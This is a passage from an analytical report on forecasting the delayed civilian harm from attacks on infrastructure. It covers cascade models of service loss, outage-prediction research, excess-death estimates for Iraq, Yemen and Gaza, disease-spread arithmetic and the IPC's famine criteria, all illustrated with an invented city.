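These indicators describe harm that has already happened. To forecast it, planners need to calculate how a loss in one service passes to the others. Detailed simulations of the flow through a network can be accurate, but they need a lot of data and computing time. The inoperability input-output model is much simpler, because it treats each service as a single unit. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it from Wassily Leontief's Nobel-winning model of how the sectors of an economy supply one another. The basic equation is:

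x = Ax + c

- **x** lists each service's loss of function, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (not working at all).
- **c** lists the loss that the initial damage causes in each service.
- **A** is a table of dependence. Each entry gives the fraction of one service's loss that passes to another.

Suppose a town has three services and an attack destroys 40% of its electricity supply (all numbers here are invented). The power station needs some water for cooling, so electricity and water depend on each other.

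| Service | Share of the electricity loss it takes on | Share of the water loss it takes on | Initial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Water | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither of the other services depends on the hospitals here. With e, w and h for the three losses, the model becomes three equations:

e = 0.25w + 0.4

w = 0.8e

h = 0.4e + 0.5w

Substituting the second equation into the first gives e = 0.2e + 0.4, so e = 0.5. Then w = 0.4 and h = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The town ends up without 50% of its electricity, 40% of its water and 40% of its hospital care.

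For any number of services, the solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The same answer comes from adding up the damage in rounds, as c + Ac + A²c and so on:

| | Electricity | Water | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial damage | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| First round | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Second round | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Third round | 0 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| All later rounds | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
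| Total | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An estimate that stopped after the first round would put the hospitals' loss at 16%, because it would count the power cut but not the water shortage. The rounds shrink because a loss that passes from electricity to water and back returns at a fifth of its size (0.8 × 0.25). If it returned at full size, the total would keep growing and the model would have no solution.

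The calculation is easy, but the entries in A are hard to find. *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences* (Sellevåg, 2021), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares three sources. Engineers can trace the physical connections, but this takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems. Economists can use national accounts, assuming that sectors that trade heavily also depend on each other physically. Users of this method often limit the initial loss to 10%, which excludes large blackouts, because a larger shock would change the economy behind the figures. Operators, the third source, usually know what a power cut would do to their own plant but find it hard to say what would happen to the people and services they supply. An assessor should therefore ask the waterworks, not the electricity company, how the waterworks would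 cope without power.

### What the equation leaves out

The model is linear, so doubling the damage doubles the predicted loss. If the attack on the town had destroyed 90% of the electricity supply, the same equations would give a final loss of 112.5%, which is impossible. Haimes and Jiang present the linear form as a first approximation to a more general model.

Real services often have thresholds. The waterworks in the invented city runs normally on backup fuel for the first 2 days of a power cut and then stops completely, so no single coefficient describes both periods. Sellevåg recommends a separate table of dependence for each range of outage lengths, from under 2 hours to more than 7 days. This would help with the backup fuel, but a 10-day repair and a 60-day repair would both fall into the longest range. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) instead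 varies the coefficients with the severity of the failure.

The basic equation also leaves out time, so it cannot represent repair. A dynamic version has each service recover along an exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. This may suit a utility that reconnects homes street by street, but a wrecked substation may supply nothing until the last part is in place. If the curve for a substation reaches 95% restoration after 10 days, the estimated loss over that period is equivalent to about 3.2 full days of supply. If the power actually stays off until day 10, the loss is 10 days.

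Even so, the dynamic version shows that disruption can peak after its cause has ended. Sellevåg simulated a 12-hour outage in a fictitious country with 13 sectors. The sectors affected only indirectly were at their worst about 40 to 80 hours after the outage began.

The coefficients also leave out improvised workarounds, such as wells and shared generators, unless somebody has added them. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) points to economic equilibrium models, which can represent a switch from one supply to another, but a besieged city may have no other supply. Leaving out workarounds makes the forecast loss too large. Assuming a smooth recovery can make it too small, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

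### What machine learning adds

Civilian researchers have tried machine learning on several parts of this problem, and its most developed use is predicting power cuts in storms. In *From Forecast to Action*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the Chinese province of Zhejiang into 4-by-4-kilometre squares and forecast outages hour by hour, up to 6 hours ahead with live outage reports or 60 hours ahead with weather forecasts. They trained the model on four typhoons, using data from 3,609 weather stations and 213,291 transformers that report their own status. They assume that a failed transformer stays off for the rest of the forecast period, so the model predicts where and when the power will go out but not when it will return.

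*Empowering Power Outage Prediction with Spatially Aware Hybrid Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports state-of-the-art predictions in four utility territories in New England, using a graph neural network, a model that learns from both places and the connections between them. Models in this field often score high because their task is easy. According to *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025), models that score above 90% often predict only whether an outage will occur, or cover a single type of event. Longer or more detailed forecasts, which an estimate of delayed harm needs, typically score below 80%.

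Fewer models predict how long an outage will last. *Graph Attention Network for Predicting Duration of Large-Scale Power Outages* (2025) estimates the duration of hurricane outages from the weather, outage severity and the characteristics of the affected communities. *Real-Time Prediction of the Duration of Distribution System Outages* (2018) describes a system that makes a first estimate when the power fails and revises it with each new entry in the repair log. An attacking force will rarely have the other side's repair logs, but it can revise its estimate when it learns that a repair has stalled.

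Other models learn how failures spread between networks. In *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks*, Tang, Piao and colleagues (2025) trained one on power, road and communication networks. On data from North America, it found 94% of the components that eventually failed, and 83% of its predicted failures were correct. Both scores varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 13 to 16 percentage points. The model also captured the threshold at which a local failure suddenly spreads through the whole network, which a linear equation cannot do. The data did not include waterworks or hospitals, so the model was not tested on the links that matter most for disease.

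Machine learning can also approximate a slow simulation quickly. In *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power–Communication Networks*, Roy and Hylviu (2026) trained a model to imitate a simulator of cascading failures. The model runs about 158 times faster, so a week of simulation takes roughly an hour. Planners could use that speed to test many combinations of repair time and fuel supply instead of a single best guess. Roy and Hylviu still check selected results with the full simulator. The model also reproduces the simulator's mistakes, because it learned from the simulator's output and not from real outages.

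Language models might help build the map of dependence from technical documents. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on documents about nine gas, water and electricity systems. The models found 197 of the 284 components that human readers had listed, or 69%. Of the 102 links between components, they recovered 4 with the right ends and direction, and only 1 of those also had the right type of relationship. Direction matters because reversing the link between a hospital and the substation that powers it would show the substation as dependent on the hospital.

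The test was strict, since a prediction could fail because of a spelling difference and the human readers left out ambiguous links. The three models were small enough to run locally, which utilities may prefer for sensitive documents, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. A vote among the models would not have solved the problem, since only 6 of the 221 proposed links came from more than one model. Nurjahan and colleagues therefore leave the final decision on each link to a human reviewer, but they have not yet measured how much the review improves the map or how long it takes.

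All the outage models were trained on peacetime events. After a storm, crews can usually start repairs once the wind drops, and they can call on neighbouring utilities for help. In a war, the next attack may come before they finish. A model trained on storms will therefore probably underestimate repair times, even if it correctly predicts which homes lose power.

### What planners may not know in a war

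Often only a utility's own staff know the detailed layout of its network. *Beyond infrastructure* (Baudot, Ehret and colleagues, 2025) describes wars in which that knowledge disappears because skilled workers leave or die and fighting destroys the plans. In extreme cases, the remaining staff can no longer find buried pipes and cables. Some workers also keep quiet about damage to avoid blame or retaliation, so a lack of reported damage doesn't prove that a system is intact.

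| What planners need | Why their information may be wrong | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of the network | Staff have left, or the plans are lost | Too high or too low |
| The current condition of equipment | Earlier damage went unreported | Too low |
| The number of people served | Residents have fled or displaced people have arrived | Too high or too low |
| Stocks of fuel and spare parts | An earlier outage used them up | Too low |
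| The time needed for repairs | Crews cannot reach the site | Too low |
| Live readings from sensors | The power or communications have failed | A silent sensor may mean an outage or only a lost signal |

An assessor should look for the date of each figure. If a repair time comes from a manual or a peacetime contract, it shows how quickly the utility could once make repairs, and somebody still has to find out how long they would take now.

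### When damage accumulates

Repairs use up the supplies and staff needed for later repairs. Crews install the spare transformer and burn the reserve fuel. Some workers are killed or injured on the way to work, and others leave because the utility has stopped paying them. Baudot and colleagues report that utilities in eastern Ukraine and Gaza had each recorded dozens of staff casualties even before the large wars of 2022 and 2023. They write that full recovery is very rare in long conflicts, and that services decline towards a point after which nobody can restore them.

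Such a tipping point can arise when a utility loses repair crews. Suppose that new damage creates 20 days of repair work each month and the crews can do 25, so they slowly clear old damage too. If the utility loses a third of its crews, the rest can do only about 17 days of work, and the backlog grows by about 3 days every month for as long as the attacks continue. A forecast based on past repair times would miss this change, because the crews had kept up until then.

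Nobody has established a general figure for the point of no return, which depends on money and access as well as on damage. The evidence comes mainly from engineers and aid workers who have watched services decline. A city may recover from what looks like collapse if parts and engineers can get in. Utilities have sometimes obtained short local ceasefires for urgent repairs, and aid agencies have stored spare parts at several sites so that crews travel less. Forecasters should state whether they assume such help, because without it the same damage can disrupt services for much longer.

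### The invented city without water

The table weights the two possible outages by their probabilities, after subtracting the 2 days of backup fuel from each repair time.

| Repair time | Probability | Days without treated water | Person-days without treated water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 60% | 8 | 2.4 million |
| 60 days | 40% | 58 | 17.4 million |
| Expected value | | 28 | 8.4 million |

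The expected outage is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 58 = 28 days. The outage does not last 28 days in either case, so an assessment should report all three figures. Person-days are each duration multiplied by the 300,000 people who depend on the waterworks. The count stops when the pumps restart, although dirty water may remain in the pipes for some time.

The result depends heavily on the probability of a long repair. Each change of 10 percentage points shifts the expected outage by 5 days. If the true probability of a 60-day repair is 60% rather than 40%, the city can expect 38 days without treated water. A reviewer who can check only one number should check the basis for the 40% estimate.

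Planners can use the same arithmetic to compare precautions. Another 8 days of fuel would prevent any loss of water in the short case and limit it to 50 days in the long one, reducing the expected loss from 28 days to 20. Making the 10-day repair certain, for example by guaranteeing access for a crew with the right spare part, would instead reduce the expected loss to 8 days.

Suppose the attack happens and the repair takes 10 days, because the utility has one spare transformer. A month later, a second attack does the same damage. The utility has no spare left, so the repair takes 60 days, and nobody has refilled the fuel tanks, so the pumps stop at once. The city goes without treated water for 60 days, compared with 8 after the first attack. A staff that reused the first estimate would expect 28 days.

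## Estimating the disease and deaths that follow

The 300,000 people who depend on the invented city's waterworks can expect an average of 28 days without treated water. To estimate the resulting deaths, planners need to know how many more people will fall ill each day and how many of the sick will die. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' attempts to count the people who died of disease, hunger or lack of health care in past wars. Their results vary greatly, partly because the wars differed and partly because such deaths are hard to count.

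### How researchers measure excess deaths

Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected had the war not happened. The basic calculation is:

excess deaths = (wartime death rate − baseline death rate) × population × length of time

The baseline can matter as much as the wartime rate. Small Arms Survey's *Global Burden of Armed Violence*, a 2008 report for the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative, includes an estimate of excess deaths in southern Sudan. For two of the three regions, the researchers used a wartime rate of 0.58 deaths per 10,000 people a day and a baseline of 0.5. The difference is 0.08, so a baseline of 0.54 would have halved the estimated excess deaths in those regions.

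In a household survey, interviewers ask a random sample of families who lived with them before the war and what has happened to each person. This works even where deaths are no longer registered, and it covers disease as well as violence. But surveys miss families that have died out or fled abroad, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties* (Daponte, 2007) discusses a 2004 survey of 988 Iraqi households that estimated excess deaths with a 95% confidence interval of 8,000 to 194,000.

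Hospital records and official death lists give names and dates, but they tend to become less complete as fighting gets worse. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing lists. Suppose one list names 600 dead people, another names 500, and 300 people are on both. The first list includes 60% of the people on the second. If it also includes 60% of everyone who died, there were about 1,000 deaths. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Two lists from the same ministry may well break that assumption, which would make the estimate too low.

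Researchers can also add up the deaths in news reports and other accounts of individual attacks. Such tallies usually cover only violent deaths, so they are little help in estimating delayed harm.

### From a war to a single attack

Daponte estimates how many civilians a war has killed indirectly by comparing two projections of the population, one with the war and one without it. The comparison can fail if something else affected the population at the same time. In Iraq, sanctions and war damaged the same services, and Daponte thinks it may be impossible to separate their effects.

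Estimating the disease and deaths from a single attack is even harder, because the rest of the war is happening at the same time. According to Talhami and Zeitoun's *The impact of attacks on urban services II*, investigators trying to show that one attack caused a disease outbreak would need to assess the damage and its effect on the service, collect health data tied to particular places, and control for other causes, such as displaced people bringing in a new strain or germs spreading through flies or dirty surfaces.

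An attack may also cause too few deaths for a survey to detect. Suppose it leads to 150 deaths from disease among the 300,000 people in a supply area. A survey of 9,700 of them would record about five of those deaths on average. It would also record deaths that would have happened anyway, and because their number varies by chance, five more could easily go unnoticed. A survey that found no increase would therefore not show that the attack was harmless.

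Simply comparing deaths in a Ukrainian winter with blackouts to deaths in a peacetime winter would not isolate the effect of the power cuts. More people die in winter even in peacetime, and how many more depends on the cold and on influenza. Millions of people have also left the country since 2022, so the size of the remaining population is uncertain, and that population is probably older.

### Iraq after the bombing of its power system

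The best-known study of delayed deaths after attacks on electricity supplies is *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992). Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and asked women about every child born since the start of 1985. Of 16,076 children, 768 had died. After adjustment for age, children under five were dying at 3.2 times the pre-war rate. The researchers estimated that more than 46,900 additional children died between January and August 1991.

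They attributed these deaths to the war and trade sanctions together, not to the loss of electricity alone. The regional figures also suggest that other causes mattered. Mortality rose to 5.3 times its earlier level in the north and 3.4 times in the south, but only 1.7 times in Baghdad. The north and south had uprisings and mass flight after the war. If power cuts had been the main cause, mortality might have risen more in Baghdad, which depended on pumped water, although services there may have been restored sooner.

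Later surveys cast doubt on the size of the increase. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares three large household surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, all of which show only a slight rise in child mortality between 1990 and 1991. The paper concludes that the 1991 survey probably understated mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards. Some mothers may have left out children who died years earlier, and many of the recorded deaths had no date.

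In the same article, Dyson and Cetorelli reject a 1999 UNICEF survey that seemed to confirm the sharp rise. They conclude that Saddam Hussein's government, which supplied the interviewers in most of the country, manipulated the data to get the sanctions lifted. But Dyson had earlier argued, in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006), that a sharp rise in 1991 was almost certain and that between 670,000 and 880,000 additional children had died by the end of 2003.

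The later surveys also have weaknesses, because they asked women about births and deaths 13 to 20 years earlier, and older women tend to leave out children who died. Still, three surveys with similar results are better evidence than one, so 46,900 is probably too high. None of these surveys measured how many adults died. Anyone quoting a total for the 1991 attacks, such as the 70,000 civilian deaths cited in legal debates, should therefore check which surveys it relies on.

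### Cholera in Yemen

Yemen had the worst cholera outbreaks of this century. Talhami and Zeitoun report more than 2 million cases and 3,500 deaths in waves that began in 2016 and 2017. By 2020, fighting had damaged or destroyed 10 of the country's 33 water treatment plants and 5 of its 12 wastewater plants. In the city of Ta'iz, water supply coverage fell from 80% in 2014 to 38% in 2017, and wastewater services declined almost as much. Case numbers appear to have been highest in areas where wastewater plants had stopped working.

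This is good evidence that failing services helped cholera to spread, but it doesn't show how many people would have fallen ill without the attacks. Cholera was already endemic, and only 50% to 60% of Yemenis had safe piped water before the war. A blockade caused fuel shortages that stopped pumps, and the country didn't have enough vaccine in stock. Some families bought from private vendors, who may have spread the disease by selling untreated water. Some researchers also blame changes in rainfall.

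A cholera outbreak with millions of cases does not necessarily cause most of a war's deaths, since most people who contract the disease survive if they are given fluids in time. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study's figures for Yemen, where direct combat accounted for 67% of excess deaths between 2015 and 2019, or about two direct deaths for every indirect one.

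### Violent and non-violent deaths in Gaza

Spagat and colleagues ran the Gaza Mortality Survey, the first survey of the current war designed to represent Gaza's whole population. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers asked 2,000 households about the 9,729 people who lived in them the day before the war began, and about children born since. The households reported 393 violent and 64 non-violent deaths among their original members. The researchers weighted the answers to match the pre-war population.

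| Deaths from 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Non-violent, total | 16,300 | 12,300–20,200 |
| Non-violent, above the baseline | 8,540 | 4,540–12,500 |

The researchers calculated the baseline of 7,716 deaths from US Census Bureau projections, and their confidence interval doesn't account for any error in it. If the true baseline were 10% higher, the excess would fall by about 770, or 9%. Such errors affect the estimate of violent deaths much less because almost none of those deaths would have happened without the war.

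The survey may have missed many non-violent deaths. Interviewers could not reach northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where 20% to 22% of the pre-war population remained. They interviewed displaced people from those areas instead, but people who stayed had less access to aid and may have died at higher rates. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. And the survey ended before conditions worsened in 2025, when a famine was declared in Gaza City.

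The two categories also don't fully separate out the deaths that failed health care contributed to. Families classified a death as violent if the person died in the fighting or because of it, so the death of a wounded person whom a working hospital would have saved would usually count as violent.

Sick people can die at a very high rate without adding much to the total number of deaths. One study found that about 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even if all of that 40% had died, the deaths would number only 400 to 800, given an original group of 1,000 to 2,000 patients. An assessor should therefore not take a low national figure as evidence that a hospital's patients were safe.

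### Multiplying direct deaths by four

A common shortcut is to multiply direct deaths by a fixed ratio, usually four. The ratio comes from the 2008 Geneva Declaration report, which compared 13 conflicts and proposed four indirect deaths per direct death as a reasonable average. The report applied this average to about 52,000 recorded direct deaths a year worldwide and estimated roughly 200,000 indirect deaths, a figure it described as an order of magnitude. It did not propose the ratio as a forecast for any particular war.

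| Conflict | Indirect deaths per direct death | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0 | Small Arms Survey |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 0.1 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.5 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 2.3 | Small Arms Survey |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.3 | Small Arms Survey |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 8.1 | Small Arms Survey |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2002 | At least 9 | Small Arms Survey |
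| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | Small Arms Survey |

Small Arms Survey gives three main reasons for the variation. People who were healthy and had good medical care before a war are less likely to die when services fail. Fast humanitarian aid that reaches those in need also prevents deaths. Finally, short, intense battles between regular armies tend to cause more direct deaths and fewer indirect ones. Kosovo had a relatively good health service, a short war and a rapid aid effort, while Sierra Leone's war lasted 11 years.

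The ratio also depends on whom researchers count as direct deaths. The figures for Iraq in 1991 imply about 111,000 indirect deaths and 33,000 direct ones. But Daponte counted only 3,500 civilians killed directly in that war, so most of the 33,000 must have been soldiers or people killed in the uprisings. Dividing the 111,000 indirect deaths by 3,500 gives a ratio of about 32. A planner who multiplies expected civilian deaths by a ratio that counts soldiers is applying it to a different group from the one used to calculate it.

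The ratio became famous in July 2024 through a letter to the medical journal The Lancet. In *Counting the dead in Gaza*, Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024) added four indirect deaths for each of the 37,396 deaths reported by then, and wrote that a total of up to 186,000 or more was "not implausible". Many readers took this as a count of people who had already died. The journal later told Jewish News that many of the deaths might not have occurred yet.

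Six months after the letter, the Gaza survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, or about one non-violent death for every nine violent ones. At four indirect deaths for each violent one, there would have been about 300,000 indirect deaths. Spagat and colleagues call their results incompatible with the four-to-one ratio, and for the first 15 months of the war they are clearly right. The letter also included deaths in later years, which a survey in January 2025 could not count. But Khatib and colleagues set no end date, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove their total wrong.

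The ratio of indirect to violent deaths can be low even when many people die indirectly. If violence in Gaza had killed 2,135 people instead of 75,200, the same 8,540 indirect deaths would have given a ratio of four.

The shortcut works even worse for a single attack on infrastructure. Planners expect the blast in the invented city to kill 2 civilians, so the ratio gives an estimate of 8 indirect deaths whether the repair takes 10 days or 60. If they found a way to spare those 2 people, the estimate would fall to zero, although 300,000 people would still lose their water.

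### A chain of people, risk, days and fatality

A better method starts from the number of people who lose the service:

deaths = people exposed × added risk of illness per day × days × share of the sick who die

Suppose dirty water in the invented city causes 2 extra cases of illness per 1,000 people a day. With 300,000 people exposed, that makes 600 extra cases a day. The table shows the deaths if 0.5% of the sick die, and if failing hospitals raise that share to 2%.

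| Outage | Days without treated water | Extra cases | Deaths at 0.5% | Deaths at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 4,800 | 24 | 96 |
| Long | 58 | 34,800 | 174 | 696 |
| Expected value | 28 | 16,800 | 84 | 336 |

Even the lowest of these results is 12 times the 2 deaths expected from the blast. These numbers are invented, but in a real estimate an assessor can ask for the basis of each one. For example, the risk must be the *added* risk, because some people would have had diarrhoea anyway. The number exposed should leave out families with a safe well.

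The share of sick people who die can vary widely. Yemen's reported totals imply that fewer than 0.2% of cholera patients died, though the reports may have missed deaths and included people with other illnesses. In 1994, cholera and dysentery killed more than 40,000 of nearly a million Rwandan refugees in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That is over 4% of everyone who fled there, including those who never fell ill. Crowding, dirty water and a lack of treatment can make the same diseases far deadlier, even without an attack on a waterworks.

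The four factors can also depend on one another. In the invented city, hospitals might cope with a short outage but fail during a long one. If 0.5% of the sick die in the short outage and 2% in the long one, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 696, or about 293. A planner who averaged the two fatality rates to 1.1% and then multiplied by the 16,800 expected cases would get only 185. This figure is too low because the higher death rate applies in the outage that also makes more people ill. Planners should therefore calculate the deaths in each scenario before averaging.

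Multiplying uncertain numbers also multiplies their errors. If all four factors are 50% too high, the estimate is about five times too high. In *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025) criticise a model that estimated 518,000 civilian deaths in Tigray by multiplying and combining separate projections for different causes of death. Their survey of Tigrayans living abroad suggests about 102,000 excess deaths (range 17,000 to 159,000) among people aged 15 and over. Deaths of children under 15, which this figure excludes, may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is a reason to report a range rather than a single number.

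The water chain covers only one way the attack can kill. The same substation may supply hospitals and homes, so planners would need further estimates, such as deaths among patients who miss treatment for chronic disease. Abukmail, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime*, developed a model of such deaths for Gaza. When planners add estimates from several chains, they have to avoid counting the same person twice.

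### When the disease spreads from person to person

The estimate for the city assumes 600 extra cases every day. That may be reasonable if everyone catches the disease from the water, but cholera patients can also infect others. A simple epidemic model includes both routes:

new cases per day = (w + b × I/N) × S

- **w** is the daily risk from dirty water.
- **b** is the number of people whom one patient would infect per day if nobody else had been ill yet.
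- **I** is the number of people who are infectious now.
- **N** is the whole population.
- **S** is the number of people who can still catch the disease.

At the start, nobody is infectious and everyone can catch the disease, so with w at 0.002 the model gives the same 600 cases a day as before. The daily number rises as more people become infectious. It falls when fewer people can still catch the disease, or when clean water and treatment reduce w and b.

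Small errors in the estimated growth rate of an outbreak matter much more in a long outage than in a short one. If daily cases grow by 5% a day, they reach about 1.5 times their starting level after 8 days and 17 times after 58. At 7% a day, they reach about 1.7 times and 51 times. An actual outbreak would slow down before then, but nobody could predict exactly when. Forecasters can correct their model once case reports arrive, but planners who want an estimate before the attack don't have those reports.

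Forecasters often calculate deaths under different scenarios. Khatib and colleagues quote a February 2024 projection for Gaza of 58,260 deaths by August if there was neither an epidemic nor an escalation, and 85,750 if there were both. Such figures help aid agencies prepare for the worst case. A commander weighing expected harm also needs to know how likely each scenario is, which these two totals don't show.

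### When an outbreak is foreseeable

Commanders can often foresee an outbreak without being able to predict its size. Talhami and Zeitoun find strong evidence that explosive weapons disrupt water and wastewater services, and that degraded services spread disease. The evidence linking a particular attack to a particular outbreak is much weaker. Engineers who repair waterworks in wars routinely warn of disease, but in their reports they mostly assume the risk instead of measuring it, because they rarely work with health staff.

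The clearest warning sign is sewage getting into drinking water. Talhami and Zeitoun think it reasonable to expect an outbreak if an attack damages a wastewater plant near a drinking water source. In Basrah, Iraq, decades of war and neglect had left sewage standing in the streets. In 2015, the city had to return to a salty, polluted river for its water. Engineers warned of an outbreak, and more than 2,000 cases of cholera followed.

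Such cases show that an outbreak can be foreseeable, but not how often one follows an attack, because the study concentrates on places with serious water and disease problems. Dirty water also can't spread cholera unless the bacteria are present. The study describes conditions in Gaza before 2021 as ripe for cholera, but the illness it reports there is diarrhoea.

Outbreaks also become easier to foresee as a war goes on, because deteriorating services raise the risk and armed forces have more time to learn how the city's systems work. Talhami and Zeitoun therefore recommend a precautionary approach, in which planners assume that damage to water services will cause disease and look for ways to prevent it. This approach suits the duty to take precautions, since delivering chlorine makes sense even if an outbreak is only possible. It helps less with proportionality, where a commander still needs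 some idea of how many people may die.

In the invented city, the staff could first find out whether cholera is present, how close the sewers run to the water mains, and how much chlorine people have at home. Suppose they learn that the substation also powers the sewage pumps and the sewers have leaked into the mains before. If that doubles the added risk to 4 cases per 1,000 people a day, expected deaths rise from 84 to 168, even with the hospitals working normally.

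## Foreseeing hunger and famine

The damage that stops a city's pumps can also leave people without food. Hunger usually kills more slowly than waterborne disease, because shops and households store food. Forecasters have published predictions of hunger for decades, so researchers can check them against what happened. But those predictions cover whole districts or countries, while a commander needs to know how much hunger one attack would add.

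### How war leaves people hungry

A family eats if somebody has grown or imported food, a mill or bakery has processed it, traders have brought it to a nearby market, and the family can pay for it. War can interrupt any of these steps. Farmers who cannot reach their fields at planting time have no harvest months later. A bakery without electricity or fuel stops the same day, even if the city has plenty of grain. When a port or road closes, food becomes scarce and prices rise, often just as people lose their wages, so some families go hungry even though the market still has food.

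The United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026) describes such losses in the wars of 2025. The war in Gaza damaged a reported 87% of cropland and destroyed fishing, irrigation and market infrastructure. In Yemen, air strikes on ports, power stations and fuel facilities reduced the flow of commercial goods and aid.

Hunger and disease also worsen each other. A malnourished child is more likely to die of an infection, and diarrhoea keeps the child's body from absorbing food. Food aid alone may therefore not be enough. In 2025 it reached 90% of the displaced people in Tawila, a locality in Sudan, but 22% of their young children were acutely malnourished and the area had a severe cholera outbreak. These figures come from *Sudan* (2025), a report by the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the main international system for rating hunger. Disease was probably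 not the only cause of the malnutrition, because rations in Sudan covered only 50% to 70% of what people needed.

### Separating an attack from a siege

An attack and a siege can each cause hunger, but together they can cause far more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the substation in the invented city also powers mills that produce 60% of the city's flour. The other 40% arrives by road, and traders could double that amount if needed. The city has 12 days' worth of flour in stock. The table shows the city's flour shortfall over 60 days, in days of normal consumption.

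| | Mills working | Mills stopped for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Road open | 0 | 0 |
| Road closed by a siege | 12 | 48 |

With the road open, stopping the mills causes no shortage, because the extra deliveries and the stock just cover the gap. Under a siege, the same damage adds 36 days' worth of missing flour. The siege in turn does four times as much harm if the mills have stopped. It makes little sense to ask what share of the 48 days belongs to each cause, since most of the shortage needs both. A planner can still ask what the attack would add to the situation as it is. An attacker who maintains the siege, or knows about it, should expect 36 days and not zero. (Starving civilians as a method of war is illegal in any case.)

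Gaza offers a rough comparison, because food deliveries increased while most of the damage remained. The IPC confirmed a famine there in August 2025, and more food came in after a ceasefire began in October. By mid-2026, according to the IPC's *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026), nearly 75% of homes and over 70% of roads were still damaged or destroyed, and farmland was largely out of reach. But no area was in famine, and acute malnutrition among children had fallen below 5% in the areas with enough data.

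Restrictions on food supplies therefore seem to have determined whether people faced famine or severe hunger, although the ceasefire also reduced the fighting, which makes the effect of the restrictions harder to isolate. The destruction also mattered because it left people dependent on aid. The IPC expected 67% of the population to face crisis-level hunger or worse in the second half of 2026, and estimated that the figure would be 90% without food aid.

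Prices can also help separate the causes. In the besieged Sudanese town of El Fasher, sorghum and millet prices more than doubled each month between July and August 2025, while food prices outside the conflict zones were stable or falling. A siege could explain that difference, but a poor national harvest could not.

### How the IPC identifies a famine

The IPC is a partnership that includes the World Food Programme and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its analysts place each area in one of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. A household can be in Phase 5, called "catastrophe" for households, even if its area as a whole is not in famine. To classify an area, the analysts look at three outcomes.

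| Outcome | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Food | 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
| Malnutrition | 30% of children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15% by arm measurement if conditions are rapidly getting worse |
| Deaths | 2 people per 10,000 die each day, or 4 per 10,000 among children under five, not counting deaths from injuries |

If clear evidence shows that an area has passed all three thresholds, the IPC classifies a famine "with solid evidence". If the evidence is clear for only two thresholds, but analysts judge that the area has probably passed the third, the IPC classifies a famine "with reasonable evidence". An independent Famine Review Committee checks the result.

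Famine can be confirmed only when people are already dying at a high rate, or very probably are, so confirmation comes late by design. In the invented city of 500,000, the threshold would be 100 deaths a day. If analysts then needed a month to collect and review the data, another 3,000 people would die, although some of them would have died without a famine. The delay in Sudan was about as long. The IPC published its finding of famine in El Fasher on 3 November 2025, based on conditions in September. The town had changed hands on 26 October, and many residents had fled.

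Fighting can also prevent a classification. The Famine Review Committee thought conditions in besieged Dilling might resemble those in Kadugli, where it accepted a famine classification, but it had too little data to decide. In August 2025 the IPC could not classify North Gaza because it also had too little data, although conditions there were probably at least as bad as in neighbouring Gaza Governorate (Food Security Portal's *Gaza Strip Crisis Monitoring*). An assessor should check whether an area without a famine classification had enough data for one.

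### How experts forecast hunger

The United States founded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985. Its analysts use a scale compatible with the IPC's. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how they work. They start from the current situation and write down assumptions about factors such as harvests, prices, conflict and aid. They use these to project households' food and income, and then the outcome for the area. They also list events that could change the forecast, such as a failed rainy season. Each month they estimate how many people will need aid eight months later.

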